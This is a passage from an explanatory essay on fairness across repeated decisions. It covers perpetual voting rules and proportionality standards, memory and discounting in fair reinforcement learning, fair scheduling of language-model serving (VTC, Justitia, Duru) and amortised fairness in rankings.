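Lackner also proposed a third requirement, that unanimous decisions should not affect the others. Otherwise, whoever sets the agenda could change the outcome of a controversial item by adding a few uncontroversial ones. Perpetual Consensus meets all three requirements. Everyone's weight starts at 1. Each round, the rule adds 1 to every weight and subtracts a total of $n$, the number of people, split equally among the winners with positive weights. If ten people with positive weights all approve the same restaurant, each gains 1 and loses 1, so nothing changes. If only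 the six lovers of French food win, each gains 1 and loses 10/6. With ties again going to the larger group, the groups get 6, 3 and 1 of the ten dinners, the Thai dinner moves up to week 7, and every weight is back at 1 after week 10.

### Can a rule keep everyone's losses rare?

A dry spell is the time somebody waits between wins. A more ambitious goal is for each person to lose only a small fraction of all rounds. That is impossible if one person accepts only pizza and another only curry, because one of them must lose at least half the rounds. Kozachinskiy, Shen and Steifer (2025) therefore ask what a rule can achieve when people's preferences seldom conflict, in *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting*.

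With two options, a pair of voters conflicts in a round if no option suits both. Let $C$ be the largest number of rounds in which any one pair conflicts. With $k$ options, the definition covers every set of up to $k$ voters. Some strategy then keeps every voter's losses over $T$ rounds to about

$$T^{1-1/k}\, C^{1/k},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. With two options and a fixed $C$, losses grow roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, so the fraction of rounds that anyone loses tends to zero.

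An example shows why the square root is unavoidable. A rule picks either pizza or curry for two teams of 100 people in each of 10,000 rounds. Each round, one member of the first team rejects pizza, one member of the second team rejects curry, and everyone else accepts both. Every possible pairing of these two members comes up exactly once. The rule must pick one of the foods at least 5,000 times, and each time it disappoints one of the same 100 people, so at least one of them is disappointed 50 times or more.

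Majority choice does far worse. Suppose one person accepts only pizza in every round, two others, a new pair each time, accept only curry, and everyone else accepts either. Curry wins every round by one vote, so the first person always loses, despite conflicting with each curry voter only once. Always siding with whoever has lost most often doesn't work either, since it can leave somebody losing about half the rounds.

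Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove the optimal bound but don't give an efficient way to achieve it. They also give an explicit rule with a weaker bound, under which losses grow roughly as $T^{2/3}$ when there are two options. Each time a voter loses, the rule multiplies that voter's weight by a fixed factor slightly above 1. It picks the option that increases the total weight least. This resembles the exponential penalty that Benade and colleagues use to control envy.

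None of this helps the ten diners, who conflict every week. When people disagree that persistently, some will lose often, so the useful question is how many wins a group can claim.

### What three people out of ten can claim

Simple proportionality covers only groups with identical and unchanging tastes. Voting theorists have a more general family of standards, which they adapted from elections for committees. A group agrees in a round if at least one option has the approval of every member. If a group $S$ agrees in $\beta$ of the rounds, Elkind, Obraztsova and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Proportionality in Temporal Voting*, define its demand as

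$$\alpha(S) = \left\lfloor \beta \cdot \frac{|S|}{n} \right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. For 3 of 10 voters who agree in all 20 rounds, the demand is $20 \times 3/10 = 6$. The standards differ in what the group gets for it:

| Standard | Requirement for any group $S$ | For 3 of 10 voters who agree in all 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Justified representation (JR) | If the demand is at least 1, some member wins at least once | One round |
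| Proportional justified representation (PJR) | In at least $\alpha(S)$ rounds, some member wins | Six rounds, possibly with different winners |
| Extended justified representation (EJR) | One particular member wins at least $\alpha(S)$ rounds | Six rounds for the same person |

PJR and EJR differ when tastes overlap. Suppose all three people like Indian food, but one also likes Greek, another Korean and another Mexican. Two Greek, two Korean and two Mexican dinners would satisfy PJR for this group, because someone in it likes the food at each of the six dinners. EJR rules this schedule out because each person likes only two of the dinners, when six Indian dinners would have pleased all three every time.

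EJR applies to every subgroup, so it protects all three members. One of them must win at least six times. The other two form a group with a demand of 4, so one of them must win at least four times. The last person alone has a demand of 2 and must win at least twice. Applied to each person alone, JR guarantees at least one win and PJR at least two.

A group that agrees less often can claim less. If the three agree in only ten rounds, their demand falls to 3, and if they agree in only three, it falls to 0. Elkind and colleagues show why a rule can't promise every group wins in the rounds where it agrees, up to its share of all rounds, which for these three would be 30% of 20. Suppose six people face three decisions. In the first, every pair has an option that only those two like, and in the other two, everyone wants something different. Each pair is a third of the voters, so it could claim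 one win. But the first decision pleases at most two people and the others at most one each, so at least two people get nothing, even though they agree on an option in the first decision.

Winning six rounds may also be worth very little, because all three standards count a vote on dinner the same as a vote on where to move the office. A group could win six dinners and lose the only decision that mattered to it. For a shared assistant, six choices about formatting would hardly make up for one about how it discusses abortion. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* lists weights for important issues as a possible extension. But somebody would have to set those weights, and groups will disagree about them for the same reasons they disagree about the decisions. Storable votes, a method that Lackner and Maly mention, let voters save votes in minor rounds and use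 them in major ones. This lets people show what matters to them, but they have to plan well to get a fair result. A more modest precaution is to keep separate counts for decisions of very different importance, so that winning trivial ones doesn't reduce a group's claim to serious ones.

### How much of the future the rule must know

Theorists distinguish three levels of knowledge. Here an online rule doesn't know even the number of rounds, while a semi-online rule knows that number but not the later votes. An offline rule has all the votes in advance. The table shows whether some rule can guarantee each standard:

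| Standard | Online | Semi-online | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| JR | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PJR | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EJR, only for groups that agree in every round | Unknown | Yes | Yes |
| EJR for all groups | No | No | Yes |

The online rule that achieves PJR is Perpetual Phragmén, which derives from a method Edvard Phragmén proposed for Swedish parliamentary elections in 1894. Each decision creates a load of 1, which the rule divides among people who approved the chosen option, giving more to those who have carried little so far. It picks the option that minimizes the highest resulting load among the people who share it. For the ten diners, it selects the same ten dinners as Perpetual PAV.

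The three lovers of Indian food can check their guarantee with arithmetic. Suppose they won only five of the 20 rounds. Their combined load is then at most 5, so in any round they could have taken on an Indian dinner and ended with an average load of at most $(5+1)/3 = 2$. The rule always picks the option with the lowest resulting load, so the 15 dinners they lost can't have pushed anyone else above 2. The seven others can therefore have absorbed a load of at most 14 from those dinners, but 15 dinners add a load of 15. So the three must have won at least six rounds.

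The rule makes each decision without information about whether the current round is the last, so its PJR guarantee automatically holds after every round. Perpetual PAV has no such guarantee when tastes overlap, even for groups whose members agree in every round.

Perpetual Phragmén can fail EJR, though not necessarily by much. In one example with ten voters and ten identical rounds, six voters all approve the same option, so EJR requires that at least one of them approve the winning option in six rounds. The rule instead alternates between two other options, and each of the six approves the winner in only five rounds.

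If the number of rounds is known, the Method of Equal Shares can close this gap for groups that always agree. Each of the $n$ voters gets a budget of 1, and each of the $T$ rounds costs $n/T$. With ten diners and 20 dinners, each dinner costs 0.5. Only people who approve an option pay for it, and the rule picks the option with the lowest cost per supporter. The three diners who love Indian food have a combined budget of 3, which is enough for six dinners.

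This method can fail badly for people who agree only some of the time. Suppose 70 of 100 voters agree in all ten rounds, while the other 30 agree in the first seven and then all want different things. The larger group outbids the smaller one in each of the first seven rounds and runs out of money. By then the members of the smaller group no longer agree, and none of them can afford a round alone. The method stops, and most ways of filling the last three rounds give those to the larger group too, which leaves the 30 voters with nothing, although their demand was 2.

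Elkind and colleagues proved that no semi-online rule can guarantee EJR for all groups. With all the votes in advance, proportional approval voting can. It chooses the whole sequence that maximises

$$\sum_{i} \left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{U_i}\right),$$

where $U_i$ is the number of rounds that voter $i$ wins. Finding the best sequence is NP-hard, but a fast search that keeps changing one round at a time, as long as the score rises enough, also ends with an outcome that satisfies EJR.

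An assistant that sets defaults as issues come up doesn't know which votes will come later, so proportional justified representation (PJR) is the realistic target. It should also collect approvals rather than rankings if it can. With rankings, no semi-online rule can guarantee even one of the rank-based versions of justified representation (JR) in *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026), and another version can be unattainable even offline.

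Checking whether a finished sequence of decisions is fair can be harder than producing a fair one. Elkind and colleagues show that deciding whether a sequence satisfies JR, PJR or EJR is coNP-complete, so no fast method exists for all cases unless P = NP. Checking is hard because there can be so many possible groups. Ten diners can form only 1,023 groups, which a computer can check one by one, but a thousand users can form more than $10^{300}$. An auditor can still test a short list of groups that matter, and a failure for any of them proves that the sequence violates the property being tested.

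### What proportionality costs

Proportionality lowers the utilitarian sum, which here is the total number of wins. Over 20 weeks, choosing French food every time produces 120 wins. The most wins any schedule can produce while satisfying JR is 112, with 18 French dinners, one Indian and one Thai. PJR requires 12 French dinners, 6 Indian and 2 Thai, which produces 92.

Teh (2026), in *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting*, works out how large this loss can get. The price of a standard is the worst-case ratio of the highest possible number of wins to the highest number that the standard allows. Teh assumes that the planner knows all the votes in advance, that every voter approves at least one option in every round, and that there are at least as many rounds as voters. When the numbers of rounds and voters are equal, the price of each standard can be at least half the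 square root of the number of rounds.

An example with 100 voters shows where the square root comes from. Ten of them share a favourite option, and the other 90 each like something that nobody else does. Over 100 rounds, always choosing the shared favourite produces 1,000 wins. JR requires each of the 90 to win once. Those 90 rounds produce one win each, and the remaining ten produce ten each, for a total of 190.

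| Rounds | No requirement | JR | PJR or EJR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 190 | 190 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 9,190 | 1,900 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 99,190 | 19,000 |

With more rounds, the loss from JR almost disappears, because one win per person takes up a shrinking share of the schedule. Teh proves that the price of JR always tends to 1 when rounds far outnumber voters. Under PJR and EJR, what each person can claim grows with the number of rounds, so the loss in this example stays at 81% however long the process runs. In general, the price of PJR and EJR can remain on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ when the number of rounds is any fixed multiple of the number of voters $n$.

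It's debatable how much of this is a loss. The schedule with 100,000 wins gives ten people what they want 10,000 times each and gives 90 people nothing. Anyone who rejects that schedule has already rejected the sum of wins as the measure of a good outcome, so they have little reason to object that PJR lowers it. The result is more worrying when a minority's choice does real harm to the majority, because approvals don't record how bad the losing options are.

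Real electorates are also very different from the worst case. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* applies these rules to ballots from U.S. elections in 2020 and 2022, treating each contest or ballot measure as one round. Proportional approval voting gave voters almost the same average number of wins as picking the most popular option each time, and it shared those wins more equally.

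The same paper tests a machine-learning version of the problem using the Moral Machine, a public dataset of people's judgements about which group a self-driving car should hit in an unavoidable crash. The researchers trained one preference model for each of 197 countries and had the models vote in 100 rounds, with options chosen to provoke disagreement. They also trained a single combined model on an equal number of answers from each country. The combined model made the same choice as simple approval voting in 84% of rounds. The proportional rules distributed wins much more equally and did better for the countries with the fewest wins. The experiment is small and the models are simple, but it suggests that setting a default by training on pooled feedback can produce majority rule even when each group contributes the same amount of data.

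### Pretending to lose

A rule that compensates voters for losing gives them a reason to appear to have lost. If an option will win anyway, a voter who likes it can withhold approval, still get the result they want and keep their voting weight for later decisions. Voting theorists call this free-riding.

*Online Temporal Voting* (Borodin and Lueger, 2026) gives an example in which a voter gains by lying under the Method of Equal Shares. Three friends vote on four weekly dinners. Each starts with a budget of 1, so each dinner costs 3/4. All three want pizza in the first three weeks, and each wants something different in the last. If they vote honestly, each pays 1/4 a week for pizza and has 1/4 left, which is too little to buy the last dinner. If one of them pretends to dislike pizza in weeks two and three, pizza still wins, but the other two pay for it and have nothing left. The pretender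 still has 3/4, buys the fourth dinner and gets the dinner they want in all four weeks.

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Approval voting is strategyproof but lets the majority win every decision. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* argues that no proportional rule can be strategyproof, citing a proof for the special case in which votes and options never change, but Borodin and Lueger regard the general question as open. They find that Perpetual Phragmén, the Method of Equal Shares and a broad class of weighted rules satisfy the weaker condition that nobody can win the current round by lying about it. This helps when people care mainly about the current decision or can't predict later ones. It doesn't prevent the pizza trick, which benefits the liar only in later rounds.

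A single liar can do no damage under JR, because the liar lies only to gain a win, and that win is enough to satisfy JR for any group the liar belongs to. Under PJR, one person's false votes can make a group that really agrees look divided, and the group can then lose a number of wins proportional to the number of rounds.

If people take turns picking an option, nobody gains by lying about their preferences, and Borodin and Lueger show that the result satisfies proportional justified representation (PJR) up to a shortfall that doesn't grow over time. But the person whose turn it is has no reason to choose an option that others also like. In simulations with clustered groups of voters, turn-taking produced the lowest average number of wins of all the rules that *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* compares.

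For an assistant, the risk depends on where the approvals come from. If the assistant infers them from ratings and gives more weight to dissatisfied users, people who understand this will mark down answers they like. Evidence that is hard to fake, such as whether somebody keeps using a feature, would be safer. Few users are likely to manipulate their ratings to influence a default tone, but organised groups might well do so to influence a default answer on a political question.

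### Voting for people who are absent

These rules also assume that everyone votes in every round. If the system treats an absent person as approving nothing, it records a loss each time. Under Perpetual Consensus, everyone starts with a weight of 1. A diner who misses the first five weeks comes back with a weight of 6 and can outvote people who turned up and lost. Ignoring absences is also unfair if people stay away because of illness or work.

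Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*, propose giving each voter a delegate, a model that learns from the voter's past votes and votes for them when they are away. In the standard set-up, a majority of 14 simulated voters and a minority of 6 choose among five options in each of 50 rounds, and the researchers average the results over 100 runs. Each option has scores on five features, such as cost or feasibility. Each voter weighs the features in their own way and approves an option if its weighted score, plus random noise, passes a threshold. The delegate estimates the weights and the threshold from the voter's earlier approvals.

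The researchers compared full turnout, partial turnout without delegates and partial turnout with them. Absences lengthened dry spells and made influence more unequal under Perpetual Consensus and under Perpetual Quota, a rule designed to match each voter's wins to the support their views have had. Absences harmed Perpetual Phragmén least, lengthening its dry spells but making influence slightly more equal. Majority voting sometimes became fairer, probably because the minority could win when enough of the majority were absent. With delegates, dry spells and inequality were typically close to their levels under full turnout, and they stayed fairly stable until voters missed more than half the rounds. Beyond that, the delegates had too few votes to learn from.

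The simulation was a favourable test. The delegates were built on the assumption that people weigh fixed features and apply a threshold, which is exactly how the simulated voters behaved. The voters' tastes never changed, and members of both groups were equally likely to be absent. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences shift as people talk to each other and learn more. A delegate trained on last year's votes could keep winning outcomes its owner no longer wants, and the rule would then lower the owner's weight for those wins. Real voters should therefore be able to see and correct what their delegates did, and the system should recalculate their weights when they do.

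## How much of the past should a system count?

Most of these voting rules keep a short record of how past decisions went for each voter, such as a weight or a number of wins. Without some such record, a system can't in general be cumulatively fair. Suppose Ann and Ben both ask for this week's only voucher, and one of them has had one more voucher than the other so far. The one who has had fewer should get it. The requests look the same whether that is Ann or Ben, so a system that uses only the requests makes the same choice in both cases and gets one of them wrong.

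Tossing a coin doesn't solve the problem, because the typical gap between Ann's and Ben's totals keeps growing. Giving Ann the odd weeks and Ben the even ones works until someone misses a turn. If Ann is away in week 3 and Ben takes her voucher, he still gets the week 4 voucher, and Ann never gets an extra one to make up for the one she missed.

### Adding a record to the state

Alamdari and colleagues express this in the terms of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The standard model assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to the next choice. What each person has received so far usually isn't part of that state, so Alamdari and colleagues add a memory $m_t$ to it, which changes after each action:

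$$m_{t+1} = \mu(m_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

Here $a_t$ is the action, $s_{t+1}$ is the new state and $\mu$ is the rule for updating the memory. For the vouchers, the memory is a pair of counters, and $\mu$ adds 1 to the recipient's counter. If fairness counts only at every tenth decision, the memory also needs to include the position within the current set of ten. Once the state includes the memory, standard learning methods work for any fairness score that is a sum of values calculated from each state.

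Alamdari and colleagues prove that a fixed amount of memory is enough exactly when people's status has finitely many possible values and a machine with finitely many internal states could work out the current one from the history. Tracking who received the last voucher meets this condition, but tracking a total that can rise forever doesn't. In practice every run ends, so the totals have a limit, but the number of possible records grows quickly. For example, five people sharing up to 100 doughnuts can have about 97 million different sets of totals.

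### Learning from histories that never happened

A learner that treated each set of totals as a new situation would need a vast amount of experience. Alamdari and colleagues' algorithm, FairQCM, learns more from each experience by also working out what would have happened after a different history. It builds on Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward for each action in each state and updates the estimate after each step.

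Suppose three people have had 3, 2 and 2 doughnuts, and the system gives the next one to the first person. The totals become 4, 2 and 2, and the system updates its estimate. It can also calculate that the same action would have changed totals of 5, 3 and 3 to 6, 3 and 3. Because it has the formula for the reward, it can update its estimate for that case too, without giving out another doughnut.

This works because past totals affect the reward but not what happens next, such as who comes to the counter. If people who had received little stopped coming, the invented histories would be wrong. The system must also choose the invented histories before it sees the outcome of its action. If it added them only after a lottery ticket had won, it would overestimate how often tickets win. Under these conditions, the basic version of FairQCM converges to the best policy if it tries every action in every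 state often enough and uses suitable learning rates.

Alamdari and colleagues tested a neural-network version in a simulated shop that bakes one doughnut per step for 100 steps. Each of five customers is at the counter 80% of the time, and a doughnut offered to an absent customer goes to waste. The reward is a version of Nash welfare, calculated from everyone's totals so far. The competing learners differed in what they remembered:

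- every customer's total
- how far each total was above the lowest one
- every total, but starting again from zero whenever all were equal
- whatever a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, learned to keep.

FairQCM stored every total and added 32 invented histories per step, in which each customer had received one or two more doughnuts. It achieved higher Nash welfare than the other learners. The recurrent network beat some of the learners with explicit counters and adapted faster to avoid wasting doughnuts.

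In the second test, a bank lends to one of four applicants at each of 40 steps. Two applicants belong to a group that starts with a 50% chance of repaying, and two to a group that starts with a 90% chance. The reward falls as the gap between the groups' total numbers of loans grows, and there is a large penalty if the bank's profit ends up below 10%. All the learners reached the profit target, and FairQCM had the best fairness score.

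In the doughnut shop, the learner that stored every total kept the same record of the past as FairQCM, so FairQCM's advantage didn't come from remembering more. But FairQCM trained on batches of 2,048 experiences, compared with 64 for that learner. It therefore needs less real experience, but not less computation, which is a good trade when each experience involves a real person's loan.

### Letting the past fade

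Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, deal with growing totals by letting old benefits fade. Person $i$'s account after step $t$ is

$$Z_{i,t} = \gamma Z_{i,t-1} + u_{i,t},$$

where $u_{i,t}$ is the benefit received in that step and $\gamma$ is a number from 0 to 1. If $\gamma = 0$, only the present counts. If $\gamma = 1$, everything counts equally, however old it is. Kumar and Yeoh cite psychological research which suggests that people also give less weight to distant events and forgive old wrongs more easily.

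Applying the formula repeatedly gives

$$Z_{i,t} = u_{i,t} + \gamma u_{i,t-1} + \gamma^2 u_{i,t-2} + \dots$$

If no single benefit exceeds $u_{\max}$, then for any $\gamma$ below 1 the account can't exceed

$$u_{\max}(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \frac{u_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

For $\gamma = 0.9$, the limit is $10\,u_{\max}$. If someone received the largest possible benefit at every step, their discounted total would approach this limit, while their undiscounted total would reach $10{,}000\,u_{\max}$ after 10,000 steps.

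| $\gamma$ | Limit on the account, in units of $u_{\max}$ | Steps until a benefit counts half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 |
| 1 | None | Never |

With the limit, a learner encounters the same range of numbers however long it runs. The limit doesn't help when there are many people. If the system divides each account into 100 levels, ten people still have $10^{20}$ possible combinations of levels.

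Averages suit an assistant better than totals, and they stay within a fixed range. But updating an ordinary average requires knowing how many steps it covers, and that number grows without limit. Each new benefit also counts for less than the one before did when it was new, so by step 10,000 the latest has a weight of only one ten-thousandth. In Kumar and Yeoh's discounted average, the latest benefit always has a weight of at least $1-\gamma$.

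Kumar and Yeoh's experiment has ten people and two items to give out at each step. Eight people's values for an item vary randomly between 0 and 1, while the other two always value it at 0.8 or more, so a system that optimised only for efficiency would keep favouring those two. Kumar and Yeoh trained learners for a million steps in total, in runs of 100 to 10,000 steps. Learners with no memory produced high inequality throughout. Learners with full totals did well in runs of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps they were no fairer than those with no memory. Learners with discounted accounts could still find fair policies in the longest runs. When the goal was Nash welfare, $\gamma = 0.9$ was enough. Improving the position of the worst-off person required $\gamma = 0.99$, because that goal gives the learner less frequent feedback.

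Full totals are hard to learn from here. A hand-written rule that gives each item to whoever has received the least avoids this difficulty, because it needs no training and works with totals of any size. Discounting also hides small, steady disadvantages. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a constant advantage of 0.02 per answer never pushes the discounted gap between two accounts above 0.2, even as the gap between their full totals keeps growing.

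### What is a newcomer owed?

Kumar and Yeoh also use discounting for people who arrive late. In their example, one person is alone for ten steps before another joins. Suppose Ann is alone first and Ben joins her, one item worth 1 arrives at each step, and the system gives it to whoever has the lower account. With full totals, Ben gets the next ten items. With $\gamma = 0.9$, Ann's account is 6.5 when Ben arrives and shrinks while he catches up, so he gets five items in a row before they start taking turns. If Ann had been alone for 1,000 steps, Ben would get the next 1,000 items with full totals but only seven with discounting.

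Kumar and Yeoh suggest that a full catch-up could be unfair to Ann, because Ben wasn't there when she received her items. That seems right if Ben had no use for the service then, but much less clear if he wanted to use it and couldn't, perhaps because it didn't work in his language. Discounting gives him five items in both cases. It also gives him five if he was there all along and the system passed him over ten times, although he then has a good claim to ten. Discounting reduces what newcomers get only by reducing everyone's claims.

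Setting a newcomer's opening balance directly would be better. Ben's account can start level with Ann's if the system owes him nothing, and lower if it owes him something. How quickly real losses should count for less is then a separate decision.

### No credit for idle time

Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*, use an opening balance of this kind to share computing capacity. Many language-model services handle requests in order of arrival, which lets one client flood the queue and delay everyone else. A limit on requests per minute prevents this but can leave processors idle when few clients are active. Sheng and colleagues' scheduler, the Virtual Token Counter (VTC), instead counts how much service each client has received, measured in tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word). In their tests, an input token counts as 1 and an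 output token as 2, because output takes more work to produce.

1. Every client's counter starts at zero.
2. When a request arrives from a client with nothing else in the queue, VTC raises that client's counter to the lowest counter among the clients already waiting. A counter that is already higher stays as it is. If the queue is empty, VTC uses the counter of the last client to leave it.
3. When there is room on the processor, VTC picks the waiting client with the lowest counter, starts that client's oldest request and adds the cost of its input to the counter. It repeats this until the next request doesn't fit.
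4. Each time the model produces an output token, VTC adds 2 to the counter of the client who receives it.

VTC charges for output as it appears because nobody knows in advance how long an answer will be.

Step 2 stops idle clients from saving up credit. Suppose Ann has used the service all morning and her counter is at 50,000, while Ben has been idle and his is at 10,000. Without step 2, Ben could send a flood of requests and shut Ann out until he had used 40,000 units. With it, his counter rises to 50,000 and they share the capacity from then on. This is reasonable because unused computing time can't be stored, so Ann took nothing from Ben by using the service while he was idle. A similar rule would stop absent voters from building up weight in perpetual voting.

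While two clients both have requests waiting, the difference in the service they receive is at most

$$2\max(w_p L,\ w_q M),$$

where $w_p$ and $w_q$ are the costs of input and output tokens, $L$ is the longest possible input and $M$ is the number of tokens that fit on the processor at once. In the main tests, $M$ was 10,000, so the limit was 40,000 units, whether the two clients had been waiting for a minute or a month. No scheduler that fills all available space and never interrupts a request can guarantee less than half of this.

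Sheng and colleagues also tested VTC on ten minutes of traffic based on logs from Chatbot Arena, a public site for trying out language models. They treated each of the 27 models on the site as a client. The gap in the table is the sum of how far each client was behind the best-served one, excluding differences that arose because a client had asked for less.

| Method | Average gap | Largest gap | Tokens per second |
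|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 434 | 760 | 777 |
| VTC without step 2 | 324 | 750 | 778 |
| VTC | 252 | 368 | 779 |
| Limit of 5 requests a minute | 84 | 144 | 340 |
| Limit of 30 requests a minute | 309 | 694 | 747 |

Step 2 cut the largest gap by half without reducing speed. The strictest limit produced the smallest gaps, but it did so by rejecting many requests, and the system processed less than half as many tokens.

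### Fairness at the finish

Users may not want equal service at every moment. Suppose Ann and Ben each submit a job that would take 100 seconds using the whole server. If they share the server equally, both jobs finish after 200 seconds. If Ann's job runs first, hers finishes after 100 seconds and Ben's still finishes after 200. Running Ann's job first helps her without delaying Ben, even though he gets no service for the first 100 seconds.

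Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Justitia*, apply this idea to AI agents that split a task into many parallel requests to a language model. The user can't use the result until all the requests are complete, so Yang and colleagues judge fairness by when the whole task finishes. In one test with two agents that merged documents, the agents took 210 seconds on average to finish under equal sharing. Running one after the other reduced the average to 166 seconds, and neither agent finished later than it had under equal sharing.

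Their scheduler, Justitia, works out the order in which tasks would finish under equal sharing and serves them in that order. It uses a virtual clock $V$, which advances by the amount of service that each active task would be receiving. A task that arrives at time $a$ and needs $C$ units of service would finish when the clock reaches

$$F = V(a) + C.$$

If Ann's task needs 300 units and arrives when the clock reads 0, its number is 300. If Ben's needs 100 and arrives at 150, its number is 250, so it goes ahead of hers. Later arrivals slow the clock down but don't change this order, so the scheduler calculates each number only once.

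Justitia has to predict how much service a task will need. Its predictions were wrong by 53% on average, but this seems to matter little. Deliberately distorting the true figures by a factor of up to three increased average completion time by only 9.5%. In tests with 300 agents, average completion time was 57.5% shorter than under VTC. 92% of agents finished no later than under VTC, and the rest were delayed by at most 26%. Always serving the shortest remaining task was about as fast as Justitia, but a steady stream of small tasks could then delay a large one forever. Under Justitia, a task's delay relative to ideal equal sharing has a fixed limit, which depends on the size of the largest task and the largest single request.

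One weakness of Justitia is that it gives shares to tasks rather than people. A user who submits ten tasks gets ten shares, and the scheduler keeps no record of how long that user waited yesterday.

### Keeping track of slowdown

Many agents make one request after another, waiting for each result before deciding what to do next, so small delays add up. Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving*, argue that counting tokens doesn't capture this, partly because the time a token takes depends on the length of the text before it and on what else is running. Their system, Duru, measures how far each agent has fallen behind an equal share of the hardware:

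$$\text{normalised slowdown} = \frac{\text{work an equal share would have allowed}}{\text{work actually completed}}.$$

An agent's normalised slowdown is the work it would have completed with an equal share of the processor, divided by the work it did complete, both measured in seconds at full speed. Suppose four agents share one processor, and one of them has spent 80 seconds waiting for or receiving answers. An equal share would have given it 20 seconds of work. If it has completed only 10, its normalised slowdown is 2. A value of 1 means the agent has had its fair share. Because the measure compares each agent with its share, it distinguishes unfair treatment from delays caused by a generally busy server.

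Duru serves the agents with the highest values first. It normally doesn't start an agent when the processor's memory is full, but it makes an exception if the agent has waited too long, by default when the agent's value reaches 1. These exceptions matter because servers often keep an agent's earlier text in memory to avoid processing it again, which speeds up that agent but can keep others out. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, keeping the text reduced the median slowdown from 1.4 to 1.0 but raised the 99th percentile, which only 1% of agents exceed, from 6.6 to 10.7.

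Lee and colleagues compared Duru with a fast existing system in 15 combinations of model, workload and hardware. On average, Duru reduced the 99th percentile of normalised slowdown by 44.4%, while its throughput ranged from 91.8% to 127.4% of the existing system's. Fairness improved in 14 combinations and got worse in one, where processing long inputs slowed down other agents' answers, a problem that reordering the queue can't fix.

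Duru's record of each agent's past is a few counters, however long the agent has been running, and updating them adds less than 1% to the running time. Unlike Justitia, Duru doesn't need to predict how much work remains.

### Taking turns at the top of a list

Recommender systems keep running totals of the attention received by the people and products they rank. For each new ranking, the method in *Equity of Attention* looks for the order that brings each one's total closest to what its relevance deserves, without reducing the ranking's quality below a set level. Spreading fairness over a series of rankings in this way is called amortisation.

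Suppose two flats appear repeatedly in the same search, and only the top one gets any attention. Flat A deserves 60% of the attention and flat B 40%. Each balance below is the total attention a flat has received so far minus the total it has deserved.

| Search | First place | Balance of A | Balance of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 2 | B | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | A | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 4 | B | −0.4 | 0.4 |
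| 5 | A | 0 | 0 |

After five searches, A has been first three times and B twice, which is exactly what they deserve.

The researchers tested the method on Airbnb listings in Boston, Geneva and Hong Kong, using guests' ratings as the measure of relevance. Ranking by rating alone made the total imbalance grow steadily over 20,000 searches. When the method could reorder the listings freely, the imbalance stopped growing and returned almost to zero each time every listing had had a turn at the top. But Boston had 3,944 listings, so giving each one a turn took 3,944 searches. Balancing also took longer on data from the question-and-answer network StackExchange, where each author appeared in only a few rankings.

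Quality requirements can prevent any balancing. In a simulation where relevance fell steeply from one item to the next and only the top place got attention, a requirement to keep even half of the original quality ruled out every change.

This method needs no special rule for newcomers. A new listing has not yet received or deserved any attention, so its balance is zero, and it starts between the listings that have had too much and those that have had too little. Full totals put Ben ten items behind Ann because they included what she had received but not what each had been entitled to.

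### What the accounts reveal

To update the accounts of flats or films, a platform also needs data about the people who search for them. Sun, Pentyala and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy-Preserving Fair Item Ranking*, point out that the central server in *Equity of Attention* has data on how relevant every item is to each user, which reveals what that user is most likely to want.

Their alternative splits each total between several servers so that none of them can read it alone. For example, two servers that count modulo 100 could store a total of 37 as 82 and 55. The user's device splits each new amount in the same way, and each server adds its part to the number it holds. The device also needs the current balances to reorder the user's list itself. Exact balances could give away information about earlier users, especially when there have been only a few, so the servers add random noise before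 sending them. In tests on three real datasets, Sun and colleagues' method made the rankings fairer to items and lost no more quality than the version without privacy protection.

An operator still needs to know whose account is whose, even with encryption. If newcomers receive extra benefits to catch up, anyone can claim them again by opening a new account. VTC gives no such bonus, but someone who uses two accounts at once still gets two shares. To prevent this, the operator has to check people's identities, which means collecting more data about them.

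Accounts for groups can require even more sensitive information. A service that wants to equalise the quality of its answers between ethnic groups has to ask users which group they belong to or guess from how they write, and each wrong guess records a benefit under the wrong group. The service could store only one total per group, without names, but then it could not tell whether later gains went to the people who had suffered the earlier losses.

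Operators can at least limit the data they keep. VTC and Duru need only a few numbers for each client or agent, not a history of requests. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, a benefit counts for less than 1% of its original value after 44 steps, so an operator that discounts at this rate has little reason to keep detailed records much longer.

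## Can decisions that are fair today leave a group worse off later?

Schedulers and ranking systems track what each party has received. That isn't enough for loans, because a record of one loan could describe either a borrower who used the money to start a business or one who defaulted and can't borrow again for years.

In a feedback loop, decisions change the people or the data that later decisions depend on. Sometimes only the data change. Gohar and colleagues give the example of predictive policing, where sending more officers to an area leads to more reported incidents there, which then seem to justify sending even more officers. Researchers often study feedback effects in lending, where a loan changes the borrower's own position because repaying it makes the next one easier to get.

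### Two rules for a fair lender

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates, so a bank must lend to the same percentage of each group. Equal opportunity requires equal selection rates among people who would succeed, so the bank must lend to the same percentage of those in each group who would repay.

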